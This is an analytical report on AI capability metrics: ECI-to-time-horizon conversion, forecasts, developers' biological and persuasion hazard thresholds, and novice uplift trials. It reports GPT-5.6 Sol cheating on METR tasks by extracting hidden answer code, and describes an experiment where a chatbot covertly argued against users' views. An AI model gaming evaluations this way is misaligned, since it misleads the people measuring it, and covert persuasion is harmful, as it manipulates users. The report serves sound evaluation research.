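A model 10 points ahead of another on the index should have a horizon four times as long, and a model 20 points ahead should have one 16 times as long. If the weakest model's horizon is 30 minutes, the other two would have horizons of two hours and eight hours. The conversion also magnifies small errors in the index. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 spans 6.5 points, so even if the rule were exact, the horizon at the top of the interval would be about 2.5 times the horizon at the bottom.

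The number of points per doubling depends on METR's task suite. GPT-4o has an ECI of about 129 and GPT-5 has 150, so they are 21 points apart. METR's estimates for the two models give a different rate on each suite:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Ratio | 15 | about 43 |
| ECI points per doubling | 5.4 | 3.9 |

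The first column is close to the rule of thumb, which dates from the time of the original suite. For the newer suite, the rule predicts that GPT-5's horizon is 18 times GPT-4o's, less than half the measured ratio. Two models are too few to establish a new rate, but they show that a conversion fitted to one suite may not work on the next.

### Two forecasts and what METR measured

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and often longer, so people have tried to predict its results. In February 2026, one forecaster predicted them for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex by extending the ECI's method to newer benchmarks. The forecaster then related the logarithm of the time horizon to the resulting capability scores, using eight models METR had already measured.

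Few scores were available for the two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only benchmark with results for both. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The forecast still put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because it had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI. The forecaster suspected that the developers had published their most flattering results, and personally guessed task lengths of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

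Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many of the same benchmarks. Its high score on ARC-AGI-2 made that test look easier, and its other results made the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro look harder. After a refit, GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of both, at 11 hours.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then corrected it to 11 hours 59 minutes in March. That was still the longest horizon METR had measured for any model by March 20, including GPT-5.3-Codex, so the extra data had made the predicted order of the two models worse. The forecaster's guess for Opus 4.6 was 27% below the corrected figure. But METR also calculated a horizon from its private tasks alone, to exclude any that models might have seen in training, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. The guess was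 about 20% above that figure.

Most of the difference between METR's two figures comes from a few public machine-learning research tasks where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. Still, leaving out a few tasks changes the measurement by 40%, and a forecast can hardly be more accurate than the measurement it predicts.

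A second forecast used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant, fitted a straight line relating that index to the logarithm of METR's horizons. The analysis reports that the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the log horizons (R² above 0.99). The line predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

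In May, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The prediction of 40.3 hours is inside that interval, but the interval is so wide that this is only weak support for the prediction. METR had also tested the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, so the forecast and the measurement may be for different models.

The consultant had expected this problem, because the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. The same line predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. The analysis recommended comparing that figure with METR's instead, because the suite had enough tasks of that length.

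Sometimes a forecast can't be compared with a settled measurement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. Nobody can determine from an ECI value whether a success achieved that way should count.

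### What a high R² hides

An R² above 0.99 is largely due to the wide range of models in the fit. METR's horizons run from about four minutes for the original GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than seven doublings. If the models in a fit have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%. Forecasters usually care more about comparisons among recent models. In a group of recent models with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the same errors would give an R² of 0.75.

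Fits like these also use few data points. METR's March analysis covered 20 models, eight of them Anthropic's, so a line fitted only to Anthropic's models has about eight points. The consultant also had to read the index values off a published plot. In the first version of that plot, Anthropic assigned the score of 130 to the wrong model, because it had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

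Newer models generally have both a higher index and a longer horizon, so time alone would produce a close fit between the two. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, six months after a larger acceleration in the ECI. Someone could derive a rule of thumb from the two growth rates without looking at any individual model's scores. Dividing the ECI's growth rate by the horizons' gives a number of points per doubling, whether or not a model that is unusually strong for its date on one measure is also unusually strong on the other.

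A better test is whether a model's deviation from the index trend predicts its deviation from the time-horizon trend. Claude models are a small example. In the February forecast, their time horizons were slightly shorter than predicted, if anything, while several OpenAI models did better than predicted. One might have expected longer horizons for Claude models, because they are generally better at software engineering than their general ECI suggests and METR's tasks are mostly software. But the forecast used benchmarks of agent work and difficult reasoning rather than the whole ECI, so it may already have included much of Claude's advantage.

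*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) suggests another reason for the close match. The paper reanalyzes METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Longer tasks were harder for models across the whole suite, but between 2 and 30 minutes, human time made almost no difference to difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

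Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on an item-response scale, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, visibly more closely than their own re-estimated horizons did. So METR's horizons behave much like ability scores expressed in hours. Since the ECI is also an ability score, its agreement with METR's horizons is good evidence that the two rank models similarly, but weaker evidence that the ECI predicts how much human work a model can replace.

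The bend in the curve makes it risky to extend the line past the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern, and the relation could be flatter or steeper there. The prediction of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview depends on the line continuing into a range where METR had no tasks.

The line also can't simply be reversed to predict the ECI from the time horizon. Suppose each extra ECI point predicts 0.2 more doublings of the time horizon, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.9. Each doubling then predicts an increase of 0.9²/0.2, or about 4 ECI points, rather than the 5 given by reversing the line. A model with a fourfold longer horizon would have a predicted lead of about 8 points instead of 10. The difference nearly disappears with an R² of 0.99, but it matters for models released around the same time, where the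 correlation is lower.

Even a perfect prediction of METR's result would describe performance only on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. METR likewise describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and has found that models do worse on messy ones. The comparison is a strong reason not to treat the predicted hours as hours of ordinary research, though it doesn't show that the ECI predicts METR's measurements badly.

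### Time horizons in other fields

METR's horizons might also have been specific to software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many of them published only an overall percentage for each model, so METR assumed a typical slope and estimated the horizon that would produce that percentage, given the human times for the tasks. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut gave horizons that were usually within 25% of the full method's results and always within a factor of two.

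Programming, mathematics contests and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more at the time, doubling every two to six months. When models operated a computer through websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could handle 100-minute programming tasks might therefore have managed computer-use tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the examined failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others, but were around two years behind.

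Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, though METR measured it by a different method, so it is less comparable with the rest. These figures are well over a year old and don't describe current models, but the spread between fields is still relevant because the ECI gives a model a single value. No single formula can convert that value into both a programming horizon and a computer-use horizon when one is 40 times the other.

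In some fields, no conversion makes sense, because longer tasks aren't much harder for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. A question about a long video may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip through the rest, so METR also tried counting only the parts of each video needed for the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, it still found little or no relationship between that length and success.

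Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with how much a job paid. METR found this surprising, since higher-paying jobs presumably take engineers longer. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The same check would help anyone who wants to express virology or hacking scores as task lengths. A benchmark that passes can also fail later, as models improve. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the weaker GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that took people longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well regardless of how long they took. As a benchmark saturates, the time horizon can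 become impossible to estimate while the percentage score is still useful.

### The harder suite of November 2026

By February 2026, METR (2026) considered its expanded suite nearly saturated. A new suite followed in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for research judgment, on which models did worse.

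Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time in METR's earlier plot as four months, an eightfold increase per year. The original paper, published in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

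The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the doubling time, and the January 2026 expansion of the task set shortened the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The trend may also be specific to work that is easy to check, since Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

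The best models have recently gained about 14 ECI points a year, and a four-month doubling time means three doublings a year, or about 4.7 points per doubling. That figure is only a ratio of two trends, but it is close to the rule of thumb. For two models 20 points apart, the rule gives a ratio of 16 between their horizons, and 4.7 points per doubling gives about 19. Both rates come from METR's earlier tasks, so anyone converting ECI values into horizons on the new suite should fit the line again.

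## Using test scores to judge whether a hazard threshold is crossed

Developers define the points at which a model becomes dangerous as capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. ECI values and time horizons have no such points built in, so developers have to decide whether test results show that a model has reached a threshold. Most thresholds describe what people could do with the model's help, but most tests measure what the model can do alone, so the decision depends partly on judgment.

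### How three developers define their thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Developing a new weapon currently requires one of the very few world-leading specialists, and a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of that specialist.

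OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process of making one without human intervention. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a threshold for models that help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

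The three developers use similar kinds of tests as evidence, and none treats a single test score as proof that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI uses automated tests as indicators and follows them with slower investigations, such as laboratory studies and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help. Google DeepMind sets alert levels on its early-warning tests so that a model should reach an alert level before it reaches the threshold. Anthropic combines automated tasks, red teaming and trials with human participants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

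Most of the numbers in these documents describe the size of the harm. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, although it uses the word only for much larger harms in its voluntary policy. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Whatever a model's test scores, the risk that it could help someone kill 100 people in one incident would meet the first definition but not the second.

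### What a pass and a failure show

Many hazard tests cover a skill that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. If a model fails such a test despite good elicitation, it probably can't help with the whole attack. If it passes, the attacker has one less obstacle, but others may remain.

Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is past the threshold. Suppose also that 95% of models past the threshold ("dangerous" models) pass a certain test, as do 60% of the others ("harmless" models). Bayes' rule gives the probability after each result:

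P(dangerous | pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 40%

P(dangerous | failure) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 5%

Failing the test changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous much more than passing does, because harmless models fail eight times as often as dangerous ones, while dangerous models pass only about 1.6 times as often as harmless ones.

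The 5% figure assumes good elicitation. If poor prompts or refusals caused 30% of dangerous models to fail, a failed test would lower the probability only from 30% to 24%. This is why Anthropic and other developers test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests measure different things. If a model passed five independent tests with the pass rates above, the probability would rise from 30% to 81%. If every model either passed all five or failed all five, the extra four tests would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 40%. Real hazard tests are likely to fall between these two cases, since scores on them tend to rise with general capability.

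What a developer should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is ten times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 30%, the developer should apply them before running any test. A pass wouldn't change that decision, so the test is useful mainly because a failure would allow the developer to leave the safeguards off.

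Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards are not evidence that the models could provide such help.

### When every model passes

As models improve, harmless ones also begin to pass, and the test gradually becomes useless. The table keeps the prior probability at 30%.

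| Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | (no model fails) |

In the middle row, a failure is still very informative, but only about 7% of models fail. In the last row, the developer learns nothing from the test. That isn't reassuring, because the models that now pass are also more capable in general, so the developer should probably start from a higher prior. But the evidence for that higher prior has to come from somewhere other than this test.

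Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests. That left performance trends, which are noisy and backward-looking, and employee reports, which are subjective. Anthropic had also changed its safety policy in February. Earlier system cards emphasized whether each test could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. The new ones must still state whether a model has crossed each threshold, but they put more weight on an overall assessment of risk.

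### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

The CB-1 decisions are simpler because Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached that threshold. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 0.221.

The model did much worse at designing DNA fragments that assemble into viruses and get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. This low score offers limited reassurance because Anthropic doubts that the automatic scoring can reliably separate working designs from useless ones. Anthropic plans to drop the test. It concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1, and it kept the corresponding safeguards.

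The CB-2 decision was harder because some evidence suggested that the model might have crossed the threshold. In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 received a small set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of these people, and its design score was above the 75th. Anthropic describes the test as "necessary but insufficient", so by the reasoning above, this result should raise the probability of danger only somewhat.

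More direct evidence came from a planning exercise in which five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, this result counts against Anthropic's conclusion. But the exercise had only five teams and tested only planning, and the plant disease specialists may not have been at the world-leading level that the threshold describes.

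The expert red teaming suggested the opposite. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, so results of this kind can depend heavily on who does the rating. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

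Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because the model rarely produced original ideas, presented overoptimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Since this decision rests on what the model failed to do, it depends on how well the testers elicited its abilities. Most of the red teaming used an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the released model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

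The wording of CB-2 had also changed by then. In April, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already did so by making such teams more productive. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later version of the policy introduced the current wording about replacing specialists, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change among its policy updates.

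The change could have affected Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The April wording, read literally, might have covered that model. The new wording is better because it is more specific and easier to argue about, but it also seems harder for a model to meet.

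Anthropic made two more decisions within ten weeks of the one on Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

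His concern seems justified. If earlier models already score near the top of the automated tests, those tests would barely register a jump in capability, so a developer would have to notice it in red teaming, where the results come from a handful of experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes the related criticism that the Mythos 5.1 decision depends heavily on tests that need many hours of human work, and it calls for assessment by third parties. Zvi Mowshowitz had raised the broader problem months earlier in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he supported that model's release but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

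### Why capability is only a proxy for risk

Even a correct judgment about whether a model crosses a hazard threshold is not enough to determine how much risk it poses. The risk also depends on who can use the model, whether any of them want to cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and what other defenses exist, such as DNA screening or vaccines.

In a hypothetical case, an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with a model's help, but safeguards prevent nine out of ten attackers from getting that help. The average chance of success is then 1.4%. A stronger model might raise the chance to 10%, but if its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attackers, the average is only 1.09%. Although the stronger model is closer to any capability threshold, it adds 0.09 percentage points of risk, less than a quarter of the 0.4 points added by the weaker model.

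Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model's ability gives one result for both products, but their risks depend on how well Fable's safeguards work and how carefully Anthropic checks the organizations that use Mythos.

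Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, so some states may well intend to use AI help with such weapons. Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic reduced the blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The reduction was meant to unblock harmless questions, so it may not have raised the risk by much.

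Outsiders can monitor some of these changes. The biosecurity organization SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found mostly stable results between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A refusal rate measured at launch may therefore be out of date a few months later.

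### How marginal risk depends on its baseline

Some developers assess marginal risk, the increase in risk over what existing tools make possible, so the result can depend on which tools they use as the baseline. OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares models with tools from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic used tools from 2023, when chatbots were available but much weaker than today's. A model could therefore show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's, even if both companies ran the same trial.

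Comparing models with the tools available in a fixed year prevents the baseline from rising with each release, but eventually every new model will be far better than those tools. The comparison will then show that AI in general has become dangerous, but will no longer help a developer decide about a particular model.

The alternative is to compare a model with what competitors already offer. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable one. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Reporting both comparisons would make the accumulated risk easier to see.

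### Conditions of use and the persuasion experiment

Developers have also set thresholds for persuasion. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. But a model's power to persuade can vary greatly depending on how people encounter it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured this difference in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 21 points.

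A developer that tested only the open conversation would greatly overestimate what a hidden campaign could achieve, and it might conclude that chatbots are poor persuaders if it tested only the hidden campaign. The comparison doesn't show that secrecy caused the difference, because the chatbot also has much more room to argue in an open conversation about a policy than in passing remarks.

A covert campaign could matter at least as much as an open one despite its smaller effect per person, because it could reach everyone who uses a chatbot, while an open campaign reaches only people willing to have the conversation. If the effects lasted equally long, an open campaign that reached 5% of a population would move average opinion by about 1 point, the same as a covert campaign that reached everyone.

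Tests without human participants are even harder to interpret. In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its harmful manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated. The persuasion experiment supports that caution, since it found a twentyfold difference between two ways of using a chatbot on real people.

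### The audit of safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds in the frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

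The audit recommends pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. Hypothetically, a rule could require that if 30% of novices complete a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help, safeguards must block at least 99% of attempts to get that help. If the developer can't meet the standard, it pauses development or release. An outsider could check whether the developer had followed such a rule, which is almost impossible with a promise to act "as appropriate".

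The scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. The audit also checked whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and it predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

### The case for and against thresholds

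The main argument for thresholds is that a developer decides what it will do before it has a finished product and competitors to worry about. Outsiders can also compare later versions of written thresholds with earlier ones and notice when a company weakens its standards. And a developer can prepare safeguards while a model is still approaching the threshold. This is useful because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, evidence about the risks of AI arrives slowly, and waiting for proof can leave people unprotected, while acting too early can lock in measures that don't work.

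Thresholds are also gaining some legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A vague threshold is hard to violate, so the fines may discourage companies from writing precise ones.

The main argument against thresholds is that they turn a gradual increase in danger into a yes-or-no question, which evaluators often can't answer with the available tests. Making the thresholds numerical would not necessarily help. Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on the virology tasks is precise, but there is no reason to think a model becomes much more dangerous between 0.79 and 0.81. A benchmark threshold can also become useless within months as models saturate the benchmark. Thresholds based on what people achieve with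 a model's help would be more meaningful, but they require slow and expensive trials.

Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a developer applies safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. This works less well for CB-2, where Anthropic expanded its safeguards without declaring the threshold crossed. The extra protection is welcome, but the threshold didn't trigger it.

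Both uses would be more credible if someone other than the developer made the judgment, but that is still rare. The evaluator METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days to test its effect on AI research. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

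## Biology: test scores and what novices achieve in a laboratory

Biology has the fullest evidence on whether high test scores lead to uplift. The leading models of mid-2025 outscored most experts on virology questions and greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions. But in a real laboratory, novices who could use those models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices who could not.

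### What the question sets measure

The biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, cover knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As described earlier, the best model scored higher than domain experts on these questions. But a correct answer shows only that the model can identify a fact, and a novice who doesn't know to ask for that fact may never get it from the model.

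LAB-Bench, also from 2024, is closer to research work. Its questions test skills such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in written protocols. Models haven't beaten experts on every part of the benchmark. On the protocol questions, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, compared with 54% for experts.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from April 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the test in September 2026, compared with about 22% for experts.

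These percentages make the experts look worse than they are. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick out all the correct ones and no others. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, an expert who judges 74% of statements correctly gets full credit on 0.74⁵, or 22%, of questions. A score of 58% corresponds to judging about 90% of statements correctly, so a gap of 16 percentage points per statement produces a gap of 36 points in the score.

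Exam questions also describe the problem, whereas someone working in a laboratory first has to notice that something went wrong and work out which details matter. Some newer benchmarks include more of this work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The tasks use raw data partly because charts and images from published papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

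*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria come from what the laboratories decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but sensible choice. Even so, current models seem much weaker at deciding what to do next than at answering questions.

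### Novices answering questions on a computer

Zhang tested whether a model's knowledge reaches the novices who use it. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding or planning task each, with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

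The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy, which rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts with the internet scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the three scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. On molecular biology, the experts scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5% compared with 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the novices' lead on other tests may come partly from working longer.

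The best model by itself scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice as much as the novices who were using models. Many of these novices would have done better by copying a good model's answers. On tests like this, the study mostly measures how much of a model's knowledge ends up in a novice's answers.

Using models made no clear difference to novices' scores on a long virology planning task. They scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both groups received a published paper that covered much of what they needed, and Zhang suspects this left the models little to add. An accidental omission from the instructions makes the result harder to interpret.

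### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of its kind, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

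The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in the last weeks of the trial. Participants in both groups had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

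The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the participants with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The success rates below also appear in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the intervals come from the trial paper.

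| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
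| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% to 62.5%, P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately and didn't adjust for the number of tests. If models made no difference on any task, four independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

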